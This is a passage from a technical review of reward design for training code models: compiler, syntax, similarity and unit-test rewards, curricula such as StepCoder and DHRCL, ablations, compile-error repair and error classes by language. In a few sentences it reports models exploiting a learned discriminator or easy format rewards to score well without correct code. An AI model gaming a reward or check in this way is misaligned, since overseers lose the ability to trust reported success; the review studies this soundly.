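StepCoder first gives the model the problem description and the solution up to one of its last conditional statements, and the model writes the rest. When the share of correct completions passes a threshold, the starting point moves back to an earlier conditional statement, until the model writes the whole program. For a solution with E conditional statements, StepCoder uses √E stages, rounded up. A solution with nine therefore has three stages, and the starting point moves back three statements at a time. Training does not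 reward or penalize the model for the part it was given.

This curriculum also makes the lower grades less important, because it shortens the period when correct programs are too rare to learn from. But it requires a known solution as well as tests for every training problem.

StepCoder's other change is to leave code that the tests never run out of the training update. In an example from the paper, one test input executes only 75% of a solution. The result is not evidence about the remaining 25%, but ordinary PPO would still raise or lower the probability of every token.

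Taken literally, this rule would cancel the compile grade, because a program that doesn't compile executes nothing. The −1 can affect training only if the training code exempts such programs from the rule.

Dou and colleagues also found faults in APPS, including missing inputs and reference solutions that didn't compile. A faulty test can give a correct program a reward of −0.3, so they checked the data by hand and kept 7,456 problems in a new version, APPS+. They then trained the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct using several methods.

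| Training on APPS+ | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| Supervised | 29.8% |
| Plain PPO | 31.7% |
| PPOCoder | 32.1% |
| RLTF | 32.7% |
| StepCoder without the curriculum | 34.6% |
| StepCoder without the masking | 35.5% |
| StepCoder | 36.1% |

These scores are a better comparison of the methods than the earlier APPS results, because every method started from the same model and used the same data. PPOCoder's additions raised the score by 0.4 points over plain PPO, and RLTF's raised it by 1.0.

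StepCoder beat plain PPO by 4.4 points. Its curriculum, which produces successes early, added 3.8 points alone, and its masking, which ignores irrelevant code, added 2.9 alone, so their gains overlap. Neither changes the reward scale. Once the four grades were in place, these changes helped more than refining the feedback on failures.

The gain was largest on introductory problems, where pass@1 rose from 53.7% with plain PPO to 59.7%. On competition problems it rose from 5.0% to 8.6%, but those percentages are consistent with a test set of about 140 problems, which would mean 12 problems solved instead of 7.

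### DHRCL changes the reward during training

*DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, 2026) replaces the four fixed grades with four separate scores, each between 0 and 1. One is the share of tests passed, and another is the similarity between the program's syntax tree and that of a reference solution. A third, the execution score, is 1 if the program runs without crashing or exceeding its limits, and 0 otherwise.

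The syntax score gives partial credit. DHRCL uses an error-tolerant parser, which can continue past a mistake that would make an ordinary parser reject program A. It calculates the share of the program's statements and blocks that contain no error, weighting each by its length. In program A, it might mark the function definition as broken and the return statement as valid. If the definition had 12 tokens and the return statement had 5, the score would be 5/17, or 0.29. This partly solves the problem of a single pass-or-fail bit, since a program with one broken line scores higher than one that is broken throughout.

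The scores count differently in each of three stages:

| Stage | Reward | Value of a |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | tests + syntax + a · (execution + similarity) | average syntax score in the batch |
| Execution | tests + execution + a · (syntax + similarity) | average execution score in the batch |
| Final | tests + similarity + a · (syntax + execution) | average share of tests passed in the batch |

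DHRCL moves to the next stage when progress stalls. It measures the current skill on separate validation problems every two training steps and fits a line through the last eight measurements. If a statistical test fails to find an upward trend twice in a row, DHRCL restores the best version of the model from that stage and starts the next one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the stage changes typically came after 140 and 280 training steps.

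Unlike CodeRL's scale, this reward doesn't always rank a correct program first. In the final stage, two programs that both parse and run get equal credit for syntax and execution, so their ranking depends on the tests they pass and their similarity to the reference. A program that passes every test but has a similarity of 0.4 gets a total of 1.4 on those two scores. One that passes only 60% of the tests but has a similarity of 0.9 gets 1.5, so it ranks higher despite being incorrect. Wang and colleagues limit this problem by choosing the final version of the model by its pass@1 on validation problems, using similarity only to break ties.

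DHRCL also varies how much each token counts. In the syntax stage, a token's weight is proportional to the probability the model gave it. If a program had two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their weights would be 1.5 and 0.5. In the final stage, the weight is proportional to one minus the probability, so the same tokens would get 0.25 and 1.75. The execution stage weights all tokens equally.

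The weighting is meant to strengthen choices the model already makes reliably before working on uncertain ones. This seems poorly matched to syntax errors in a strong model. If the model nearly always writes a required colon, omitting it is a low-probability choice, and the syntax stage assigns little of the penalty to it. The weighting still raised the average score from 49.4% to 50.3%, while reversing the order gave 49.2%.

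### Graded and pass-or-fail rewards on the same model

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DHRCL and several other rewards on KodCode, a set of synthetic coding problems. All the methods used the same training budget and eight samples per problem. The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over three training runs. VeRPO, the strongest of the other rewards, is based on partial test results and takes difficulty into account.

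| Benchmark | Before training | Pass or fail | Share of tests passed | VeRPO | DHRCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.0 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| BigCodeBench-Full | 35.9 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.6 | 38.3 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 | 23.7 | 27.8 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| CodeElo | 16.2 | 26.6 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
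| Average | 44.8 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

The plain pass-or-fail reward produced 3.1 of the 5.5 points of total improvement. DHRCL's advantage over that reward ranged from 1.1 points on HumanEval, where the model had little room to improve, to 4.8 on CodeElo, a set of competition problems. DHRCL's 1.1-point lead over VeRPO has a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to the particular problems in the benchmarks. But Wang and colleagues adapted the rival methods to this setup themselves, and the original developers might have achieved better results with them.

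The training logs support the theoretical case for partial credit. With the pass-or-fail reward, 66% of the groups of eight had almost identical scores, so the model learned almost nothing from them. Rewarding the share of tests passed cut this to 43%, and DHRCL cut it to 20%. DHRCL reached the pass-or-fail model's final validation score with about half the training steps and 55% of the GPU time.

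AceCoder, which scores programs with a separate learned model, left only 14% of groups without a useful signal. But its average pass@1 was 48.5%, about the same as when the reward was the share of tests passed. Having fewer groups without a signal isn't enough, because the reward differences within a group also have to favor correct programs.

The schedule also affected the results. When Wang and colleagues added up all four scores from the start, the average was 49.1%, slightly below VeRPO. Changing stages at fixed times raised it to 49.6%, and changing them when progress stalled raised it to 50.3%. Much of DHRCL's advantage therefore depends on when each score counts most, which the original four-grade scale never changes.

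In other recent work, Yao and colleagues' type-checking experiments separate code that can't run from code that fails every test, but the rule-guided C-to-Rust system does not.

The choice of reward seems to matter less for stronger models. DHRCL's lead over the pass-or-fail reward was 2.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, 2.4 for the 8-billion version and 1.9 for the 14-billion version. A developer has to weigh that lead against DHRCL's extra requirements. Besides the tests, which are all a pass-or-fail reward needs, DHRCL requires a reference solution for every problem, an error-tolerant parser and a set of validation problems to time its stages.

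## How much of the gain comes from the compile reward itself

CompCoder, PPOCoder and RLCF all led models to write more code that compiles, but each combines a compile reward with other components. CompCoder adds a discriminator, PPOCoder adds similarity to a known solution, and RLCF adds extra Java training and a different kind of discriminator. Ablations, which remove one part of a method and measure the result, give an idea of how much the compile reward contributes.

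The RLCF figures in the table come from *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole and colleagues, 2023), another version of the RLCF paper. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| System | Before training | Without the compile reward | Full system | Share of the gain without the compile reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCoder, Python completion | 46.8% | 82.0% | 94.5% | 74% |
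| PPOCoder, Java to Python | 60.6% | 87.9% | 92.1% | 87% |
| RLCF, CodeGen | 60.7% | 66.2% | 71.8% | 49% |
| RLCF, CodeT5 | 56.4% | 59.9% | 62.7% | 55% |

The models made between half and seven eighths of their gains without a compile reward. CompCoder still used a compiler for this part of its gain, to label the training data for its discriminator. In the RLCF rows, the middle column shows ordinary next-token training on Java with no compiler feedback. That training also leaves out RLCF's discriminator, so the other half of RLCF's gain can't all be attributed to the compile reward.

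### Two parts of CompCoder do much of the same work

Wang and colleagues tested six combinations of CompCoder's parts on the 25-token completions.

| Parts used | Compile rate | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT alone | 46.84% | 64.47 |
| Discriminator in training | 64.88% | 65.46 |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.48% | 64.71 |
| Discriminator in training and selection | 81.96% | 65.24 |
| Reinforcement learning and discriminator in training | 83.14% | 64.43 |
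| All parts | 94.48% | 64.53 |

(The paper's text swaps the labels of the second and third rows at one point, but the differences it calculates elsewhere agree with the table.)

Reinforcement learning alone produced 62% of the full gain, and the discriminator without reinforcement learning produced 74%. These add up to more than 100% because the two fix many of the same errors. Reinforcement learning therefore adds less when the discriminator is already in use. It adds 29.6 points to plain CodeGPT, 18.3 points to a model trained with the discriminator, and 12.5 points when the discriminator also selects the output.

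The contribution looks steadier as a share of the remaining compile failures, of which reinforcement learning removed 56% in the first case, 52% in the second and 69% in the third. So the compile reward was effective in CompCoder, even though most of the headline gain did not depend on it.

Adding reinforcement learning did not bring the completions closer to the original code. Edit similarity was highest with the discriminator alone and fell by about a point or less when Wang and colleagues combined the two. They report one figure per combination and no repeat training runs, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ. With 5,000 test functions, the choice of functions should shift a compile rate by only about a point either way.

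Whenever the discriminator trains, the language model also gets more next-token training on real functions. The experiment has no control model that received only this extra training, so the 18-point gain from adding the discriminator can't be credited entirely to learning about compilation. RLCF's results show that extra training alone can raise the compile rate by several points.

### Similarity to a reference can stand in for a compiler

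PPOCoder's gains in Java-to-Python translation came mostly from the terms that reward similarity to a reference solution. Shojaee and colleagues trained models with different combinations of these terms, with and without the compile reward.

| Similarity measured by | Compile rate without the compile reward | Compile rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| Syntax tree | 80.1% | 87.4% |
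| Both | 87.9% | 92.1% |

The compile reward added between 4 and 7 points in each of the three comparisons. In the last row it removed about a third of the remaining failures, or roughly 21 of the 496 test programs. A difference of that size could partly be luck, but the reward helped every time, so its effect is probably real. The absolute rates are more doubtful, because in this translation direction unchanged Java code supposedly compiled as Python 22% of the time.

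The syntax-tree term's large contribution makes sense because all the reference solutions compile and Python's checker tests little besides syntax. A model that learns to reproduce the references' structure will therefore also learn to pass the checker. The term also has an advantage over the compile reward, because a translation with one broken line still gets credit for the parts that match.

This substitution should be harder in languages whose compilers check types, since two programs can have the same tree shape but different types. Translation from Python to C# would therefore be a better test. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the ablation for it, but published those results only as charts.

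A learned judge of similarity didn't work as a substitute for compiler feedback. When Jain and colleagues trained CodeT5 with RLCF's discriminator alone, the model drifted far from its starting point and its compile errors rose sharply. The discriminator is a language model, and a policy can find code that it scores highly despite obvious mistakes. PPOCoder's matching terms compare trees and data flow by fixed rules, which probably makes them harder to exploit in this way.

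### What a compile reward does alone

The evidence on a compile reward without these helpers is mixed. Reinforcement learning alone raised CompCoder's compile rate by 30 points. For Java-to-Python translation, however, Shojaee and colleagues call the improvement from the compile reward alone "still minor" and show its size only in a chart.

They suggest that the reward is too sparse, since the model gets only one signal, at the end of each program. But CompCoder's reward was equally sparse, and the translation model had plenty of successes and failures to learn from, because its code already compiled 61% of the time. In theory, PPOCoder's KL penalty was also weak enough for an ideal learner to reach a compile rate of nearly 100%.

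A more likely explanation is the length of the output. CompCoder's model wrote 25 tokens before each compile check, while PPOCoder's wrote a whole program of up to 400 tokens. With only 25 tokens, it is much easier to learn which one caused a failure. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so this remains a guess.

The training method mattered too. Shojaee and colleagues found that adding the KL penalty to the compile reward markedly improved the compile rate. An ideal learner would not gain from this penalty, because discouraging changes from the old model can only reduce the best achievable compile rate. The penalty seems to have helped by keeping training stable. Simple policy gradients did worse than policy gradients with a value function, and PPO did best. Raising the number of samples per program from 1 to 10 helped, but using more than 10 made the results slightly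 worse. A weak result from a compile reward may therefore be due to poor training settings as much as to a poor reward.

### The compile rate and correctness can move in opposite directions

Jain and colleagues provide the most useful test of a compile-only reward because they ran unit tests afterwards. As a control, they adapted CodeRL to give +1 to a program that compiled and −1 to one that didn't. The "supervised penalty" in the table doesn't use reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the reference solution and lowers the probability of the one token where the compiler reported an error. All scores are for single samples on MBJP, the set of basic Java problems.

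| Training | CodeGen: compile rate | CodeGen: pass@1 | CodeT5: compile rate | CodeT5: pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.68% | 4.54% | 56.44% | 4.17% |
| More Java | 66.18% | 5.20% | 59.90% | 4.68% |
| Supervised penalty | 66.83% | 5.03% | 63.90% | 5.93% |
| Compile reward only | 72.39% | 3.62% | 61.65% | 4.15% |
| RLCF, fixed discriminator | 70.02% | 5.04% | 63.62% | 6.60% |
| RLCF | 71.82% | 5.08% | 62.68% | 6.32% |

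For CodeGen, the compile-only reward produced the highest compile rate in the table and the lowest pass@1. The share of compiling programs that passed their tests fell from 7.5% to 5.0%. Filtering out only the programs that don't compile cannot lower pass@1 on any task, so the training must have shifted the model toward worse compiling programs. CodeT5's compile rate rose by 5 points with no change in pass@1.

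CodeGen's pass@1 fell by less than one percentage point, or about two problems out of 194. It also solved fewer problems within 100 tries, 18 compared with 22 before, while CodeT5 improved from 18 to 25. These results are weak evidence that a compile-only reward harms correctness, but strong evidence that a higher compile rate doesn't guarantee more working code.

Full RLCF did better on correctness, but it differs from the control in more than its discriminator. It also uses PPO rather than CodeRL's algorithm, cuts programs at the first error, and penalizes problems such as unused variables. A comparison within RLCF better isolates the discriminator's effect. When CodeT5 trained with a discriminator that had not been trained beforehand to judge programs, the compile rate was 63.84% and pass@1 was 5.18%. With a discriminator trained beforehand, the compile rate was slightly lower, at 62.68%,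 but pass@1 rose to 6.32%. The discriminator seems to have improved correctness without helping the code compile.

RLCF starts reinforcement learning from models that have already had the extra Java training, so the second row is the best baseline for measuring its effect. Against that baseline, reinforcement learning raised CodeGen's compile rate by 5.6 points and slightly lowered its pass@1. CodeT5's compile rate rose by only 2.8 points, but its pass@1 rose by 1.6 points.

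The supervised penalty produced a higher compile rate than RLCF for CodeT5, but not for CodeGen. Jain and colleagues attribute the supervised method's weaker overall results to overfitting, because it rewards only the reference solutions and penalizes only one token in each failing program. The CodeT5 result still shows that a compiler can be useful in training without reinforcement learning.

Small differences here are also weak evidence because Jain and colleagues tested each model at three sampling temperatures and reported results from the one with the best pass@k. Code usually compiles more often at low temperatures, so some differences in compile rate could come from the choice of temperature. The tables give no confidence intervals or results from repeat training runs.

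### A "compiler signal" that includes unit tests

Another of PPOCoder's ablations seems to show that compiler feedback greatly improves correctness. Shojaee and colleagues report that rewarding the model with only the "compiler signal" increased pass@80 on MBPP, the set of short Python problems, by about 16%. Adding the similarity terms increased it further.

However, these models were trained on APPS, where PPOCoder's compiler signal is CodeRL's four-grade scale, which includes test results. The result therefore shows the effect of a reward based mainly on tests. Measuring the compile grade's contribution would require a comparison with the same reward modified to give compile errors the same grade as other failures.

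The same problem affects the positive correlation between compile rate and pass@1 that Shojaee and colleagues found across versions of the reward. A reward that includes tests should improve both, even if the compile grade has no effect.

### Adding format and syntax rewards to unit tests

The May 2026 study of diffusion models comes closer to isolating these grades. Ouyang and colleagues started with a unit-test reward and added others, including a format reward for extractable code and a syntax reward for code that parses.

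DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder were trained for one pass through the hard training problems, with ten samples per problem and a method similar to GRPO. The scores below again count a problem as solved only if all three sampled programs pass.

| Reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | DiffuCoder: LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | Dream-Coder: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9% | 14.9% | 69.1% | 3.6% |
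| Tests, format | 48.0% | 8.9% | 68.5% | 8.7% |
| Tests, format, syntax | 53.0% | 10.7% | 67.1% | 9.3% |
| Tests, format, syntax, Pylint | 54.1% | 10.8% | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Tests, format, syntax, similarity | 49.6% | 8.4% | 70.9% | 9.3% |
| All five | 53.9% | 9.9% | 66.5% | 11.1% |

On LiveCodeBench, the format and syntax rewards together raised Dream-Coder's score from 3.6% to 9.3% and cut DiffuCoder's from 14.9% to 10.7%. Most of the change in both models came from the format reward. Adding the syntax reward then raised their scores by only 0.6 and 1.8 points, respectively. Only the syntax reward resembles a compile reward, so the study gives little evidence that such a reward helps or harms much when tests are present.

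Dream-Coder's improvement was also limited to LiveCodeBench. The format and syntax rewards slightly lowered its scores on HumanEval and MBPP.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the easy rewards, those for format and syntax, can dominate training. These rewards rose quickly and then stayed near their maximum while the test reward stayed low, so the total reward could increase without the programs becoming more correct. The researchers argue that this hurt DiffuCoder because its test reward was already informative, and that Dream-Coder benefited because its test reward was too low to learn from.

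The explanation has problems because, under GRPO, a format reward that every sample earns no longer affects training. The reward could still matter in a group of ten samples where one has unusable formatting and all ten fail their tests. The badly formatted sample would be 0.9 points below the average and the others 0.1 above it, so training would reinforce nine wrong programs. But this would happen less often as formatting improved.

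It is also hard to describe DiffuCoder's test reward as informative, since it stayed near zero throughout training.

DiffuCoder scored 14.0% on LiveCodeBench with the format reward alone, almost as high as with tests alone, but only 8.9% with both. These scores also make it hard to argue that the format reward hurt the model by drowning out the tests, because removing the tests completely should then have been at least as harmful.

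Training on tests alone may have made Dream-Coder worse at formatting its answers for LiveCodeBench, and the format reward may have corrected this, although the Pylint reward also requires code that a script can extract and parse, and Dream-Coder scored only 4.0% with that reward alone. Answer length may also play a part, since the study cut off all answers at 256 tokens and some combined rewards made DiffuCoder's answers longer. Ouyang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

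Chance could plausibly explain at least some of the pattern, because each result comes from a single training run and all the runs used the same random seed. The results also don't include scores from before training, so we can't tell whether the format reward improved Dream-Coder or only avoided damage from the tests-only reward. Repeating the runs with different seeds would be more informative than trying more combinations of rewards.

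Adding format and syntax rewards increased the time per training sample only slightly, from 29.3 to 29.8 seconds for DiffuCoder and from 26.5 to 28.8 seconds for Dream-Coder.

### Using the compiler when the model writes code

A much simpler use of the compiler is to check a program before giving it to the user and try again if it fails.

CompCoder's ablation compares training with selection fairly directly. Using the discriminator both in training and to choose among five candidates gave a higher compile rate than reinforcement learning alone, and a real compiler would have chosen at least as well as the discriminator.

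Before RLCF training, CodeGen wrote at least one compiling program in ten attempts for 86.2% of the Java problems. Sampling up to ten times until javac accepted a program would therefore have beaten the RLCF-trained model's single-sample compile rate of 71.8%. The same is true for CodeT5 (84.9% against 62.7%) and GPT-2 (66.9% against 53.1%). Training still helped when the models had ten attempts, raising CodeGen's figure from 86.2% to 90.5%.

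### Letting a model read its compile errors

Showing the model the error message should be more efficient than sampling again without it. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tested this on 699 programming tasks in C, using 16 models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters. If gcc rejected a program, the model received the code and the error message and tried to fix it, with up to five attempts in total. The study involved no training.

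| Model | Compile rate, one attempt | Compile rate, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 2 (135M) | 2.9% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 32.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 18.0% | 97.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 48.4% | 73.7% |
| Code Llama (7B) | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 92.0% | 99.9% |

The compile rate rose by 5.3 to 79.4 points, with a median of 13.5. Code Llama and Mistral started at about the same rate as CodeGPT did in CompCoder and gained 31 and 25 points. CompCoder gained 30 points from reinforcement learning alone. The tasks and languages differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but repair can produce gains of that size.

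The 79-point gain for the small Qwen model is unusual and probably doesn't reflect ordinary repair. Its second attempts shared almost no text with its first, so it seems to have started again rather than fixed its mistakes. The smallest models gained much less, perhaps because they couldn't use the error messages.

Of the programs that repair made compilable across all 16 models, two thirds first compiled on the second attempt and only 5% on the fifth.

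Kjellberg and colleagues conclude that repair didn't change what the programs did, but they base this mainly on similarity to known solutions. They tested whether programs worked for only three tasks, using 48 programs with repair and 48 without. With repair, the number of incorrect programs was 14 instead of 26, while partly correct ones rose from 10 to 18 and fully correct ones from 12 to 16. Fully correct programs therefore made up about a third of the net improvement, although the numbers are very small.

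The study also gives a rare indication of how much compile rates vary by chance. Each model's first attempts in the repair experiment used the same prompt as the one-attempt experiment, so they were effectively a repeat measurement. The two rates typically differed by less than 2 points, but the larger Qwen model's rate went from 62.7% to 68.5%. This variation comes from sampling alone. Separate training runs could differ more, which is a reason for caution about the smaller effects in the ablations.

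### Checking code before it is finished

Repair wastes effort if the model makes a mistake near the start and then writes a long program. Type-constrained decoding avoids this by blocking any token that would make a type error unavoidable. In the TypeScript experiments described earlier, it more than halved compile errors and increased the share of programs that worked.

None of these figures comes from a test that compared training with generation-time checking using the same model, tasks and computing budget. CompCoder's comparison comes closest, but its selection method also involved some training.

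RLCF and repair also need extra computing at different times. RLCF training took about five days on four GPUs for the 350-million-parameter CodeGen and about seven for CodeT5. After that, generating a program takes the same amount of computing as before. Repair needs no additional training, but it requires more attempts for every difficult request. The published counts work out to an average of 2.4 attempts per task for Code Llama, and each repair prompt is longer than the original because it includes the failed code and the error.

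Training therefore helps most when a weak model has to serve many requests, or when the compiler is too slow to run each time. A stronger model has far fewer repair attempts to avoid. Llama 3.3 averaged 1.07 attempts per task, so even training that eliminated all its compile errors would have avoided only 49 repair attempts across the 699 tasks.

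## Which errors fall and which remain

Models released in 2024 and 2025 write self-contained programs that usually compile. *Unreliable in Practice* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested seven of them on 1,651 programming-contest problems in C++, Java, C and Rust. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 115,570 first attempts per language. Rust had the most programs that failed to compile, with 23,416, followed by C with 12,304, C++ with 9,953 and Java with 6,996. These counts may include later attempts that some models made after seeing test results, so the failure rate for first attempts was at most 8.6% in C++, 6.1% in Java, 10.6% in C and 20.3% in Rust.

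Code that has to fit into a larger project is much harder. First attempts failed to compile 65.9% of the time in the repository-level Rust tests described earlier, which included the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

The models differ even more than the languages do. The table covers each model's 8,255 first attempts in C++ with the plainer of the two prompts. One program can contain several errors, so the third column is again an upper limit.

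| Model | Compile errors | Share of first attempts that failed, at most | Missing imports | Incompatible types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 2,486 | 30.1% | 1,331 | 569 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 1,211 | 14.7% | 620 | 270 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) | 1,019 | 12.3% | 571 | 198 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (14B) | 970 | 11.8% | 542 | 227 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 571 | 6.9% | 532 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 347 | 4.2% | 198 | 49 |
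| gpt-oss (120B) | 102 | 1.2% | 1 | 30 |

Gemini's failures are almost all missing imports. Without those, at most 0.5% of its first attempts would have failed. The largest model, gpt-oss, made that mistake once. (The published breakdown leaves 44 of its 102 errors unassigned.)

One of the two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models is the code-specialized version of the other. It made 61% fewer errors than the general model, but the mix of error types hardly changed. Missing imports were 54% of the errors in the general model and 56% in the code model, and incompatible types were 23% in both. Ordinary training on code, without a compiler, can evidently reduce the main classes of compile error together.

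### Missing imports and mismatched types

Nogueira and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, one of the models under study, to sort the errors into classes. On 300 programs that two people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs exactly for 84% to 91% of programs, depending on the language. Each column below gives shares of all errors in that language under the plainer prompt.

| Class | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
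|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 56.6% | 8.1% | 35.5% | 20.5% |
| Incompatible types | 20.3% | 43.0% | 21.9% | 43.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 6.1% | 15.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Undeclared function | 6.8% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 1.4% |
| Field or method that doesn't exist | 3.5% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| No public class | 0% | 16.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership and lifetimes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Traits and type bounds | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 6.1% |
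| Other | 1.6% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

In a typical missing-import error, GPT-4.1 mini used the type `uint32_t` in C++ without including the header `<cstdint>`. C and C++ need an explicit include even to print a line of text, while Java and Rust load their most common types automatically. This probably explains much of the difference between the columns. In a typical Java type error, a model applied the remainder operator to an ordinary number and a `BigInteger`, an object that Java uses for numbers of any size.

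Type errors make up a high share of the errors in Java partly because the models missed far fewer imports there than in C++. They made 1,551 type errors in Java and 1,358 in C++. They made many more in Rust, 5,616.

The two rows for undeclared functions and nonexistent fields or methods come closest to measuring invented library functions. Together they account for 10% of the errors in C++, 7% in Java, 20% in C and 5% in Rust. Some of these are probably helper functions that the model called but never defined, so invented library calls are likely a small share of the errors in these contest programs. They may matter more in projects that use many unfamiliar libraries.

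The C column also depends on the compiler version, since older versions of gcc would have accepted some of the programs that failed here.

Nogueira and colleagues dropped the two syntax classes from the scheme they adapted, so mistakes such as a missing bracket or semicolon should end up under "Other". Human labellers used "Other" only 25 times across the 300 programs. GPT-4.1 mini missed a good number of those, so the true share of "Other" is probably higher than the last row suggests, but syntax errors can't have been common.

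A Python compile reward checks little besides syntax, so it would leave nearly every mistake in the table unpenalized. It would have helped CodeGPT in 2022, which often failed to produce syntactically valid code, but models like these seven rarely make most of the errors it would target.

The mix of errors changes somewhat as problems get harder. From the easiest to the hardest of four difficulty levels, missing imports fell from 38.9% of errors to 25.7%, while undeclared variables rose from 4.4% to 7.9% and incompatible types from 29.4% to 34.0%. Longer programs have more names and types to keep consistent, but they need only slightly more imports.

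### Removing an error without training

Changing the prompt can reduce some of these errors. When Nogueira and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, missing imports in C++ fell by about 37%, from 3,795 to roughly 2,400. All other errors combined rose by about a fifth, so the total fell by 12%.

Most models also got up to two more attempts after seeing feedback on a failed program. The table shows what happened to programs with each class of error.

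| Class | Error remains | Error gone, tests still fail | All tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Incompatible types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Undeclared function | 13.7% | 78.4% | 7.9% |
| Field or method that doesn't exist | 15.7% | 70.0% | 14.3% |
| Ownership and lifetimes | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |

A fifth of the missing imports remained after feedback, even though the fix is a single line, so the conclusion that feedback reliably resolves such surface errors seems too generous. A simple script that adds common headers would probably do better than either feedback or a compile reward.

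More importantly, removing the error rarely produced a working program. Of the programs that no longer had a missing import, 15% passed all tests, compared with 12% for incompatible types and 7% for undeclared variables. A forgotten header can occur in an otherwise sound program, whereas an undeclared variable may mean that the model failed to keep the code consistent. The value of removing a compile error therefore seems to depend on its class, although fewer than 20% of programs passed even in the best classes. These were contest problems, mostly attempted by fairly small models, and some of the programs in the middle column may have failed because of a different compile error.

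### What replaced the compile errors in translated code

Few training studies publish results for separate classes of compile error, but several report what kind of failure each program had. The most detailed results are for PPOCoder, which combined a compile reward with similarity to a reference solution. Shojaee and colleagues tested its translation models on TransCoder, a benchmark of functions in C++, Java and Python with unit tests. They excluded the roughly 30% of functions that also appeared in the training data, leaving 312 to 329 per language.

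Each cell gives the percentage of translations before and after reinforcement learning.

| Translation | Compile error | Runtime error | Failed test | Timeout | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 42.4 → 17.4 | 6.8 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 5.9 | 3.9 → 1.4 | 39.9 → 72.1 |
| C++ to Python | 25.2 → 1.1 | 25.1 → 28.1 | 11.2 → 13.0 | 1.7 → 0.7 | 36.8 → 57.1 |
| Java to C++ | 47.9 → 19.7 | 1.8 → 2.8 | 4.2 → 11.4 | 0.9 → 0.5 | 45.2 → 65.6 |
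| Java to Python | 35.5 → 0.2 | 21.4 → 20.1 | 6.8 → 10.9 | 8.9 → 16.7 | 27.4 → 52.1 |
| Python to C++ | 59.9 → 33.5 | 1.4 → 3.5 | 11.1 → 23.2 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 26.1 → 39.0 |
| Python to Java | 48.3 → 7.8 | 9.0 → 11.2 | 19.4 → 15.9 | 7.4 → 13.6 | 15.9 → 51.1 |
| Overall | 43.2 → 13.3 | 11.1 → 11.5 | 9.95 → 13.4 | 4.05 → 5.6 | 31.9 → 56.3 |

The paper reports that 37.4% of Java-to-Python translations were correct before training. This is almost certainly a misprint for 27.4%, because the five outcomes add up to 110% with the printed figure and 100% with 27.4%. Using 27.4% also makes the average over the six translation directions match the published 31.9%.

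Overall, compile errors fell by 29.9 percentage points and correct translations rose by 24.4. The other three kinds of failure rose by a combined 5.4 points. The table compares totals and doesn't follow individual programs, so these figures don't establish that four out of five repaired programs were correct. Training may have moved some translations from a compile error to a wrong answer and others from a wrong answer to a correct one, and the totals would show only the net change in wrong answers.

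The small rises in later failures are to be expected when more programs compile, because a program that doesn't compile can't crash or time out. As a share of translations that compiled, runtime errors fell from 20% to 13%, failed tests from 18% to 15% and timeouts from 7% to 6%.

Compile errors fell by 25 percentage points in C++ to Java translation and by 26 in Python to C++. In C++ to Java, every other kind of failure fell too, so correct translations rose by 32 points. In Python to C++, correct translations rose by only 13 points, and the share of all translations that failed tests more than doubled, from 11.1% to 23.2%. Among the Python to C++ translations that compiled, the share that failed tests also rose, from 28% to 35%.

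One plausible reason is that C++ and Java are similar in structure and both declare types, so a translation that fails to compile may need only a small correction. Python code usually doesn't state its types, so the model has to infer them. It can choose a type that compiles in C++ but is wrong for the task, such as an integer where the Python function would return a fraction. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

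In Python to Java, the direction with the largest gain, failed tests fell but timeouts nearly doubled. The same happened in Java to Python. Shojaee and colleagues say that infinite loops usually cause the timeouts. Compilers give no warning about most such loops.

The errors that remain depend on what the target language's compiler checks. Training removed at least 96% of compile errors in translations into Python, where the check catches little besides syntax errors. It removed 59% and 84% in the two directions into Java, and 59% and 44% in the two into C++. This suggests that models learn to avoid syntax errors more easily than errors in names and types. In one example from the paper, CodeT5 made both kinds of error when translating a PHP program into Python. It put a `for` loop on the wrong line, then used the variable `i` in a loop that counted with `j`. A Python compile reward can penalize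 the misplaced loop but not the wrong variable.

### Java errors after RLCF

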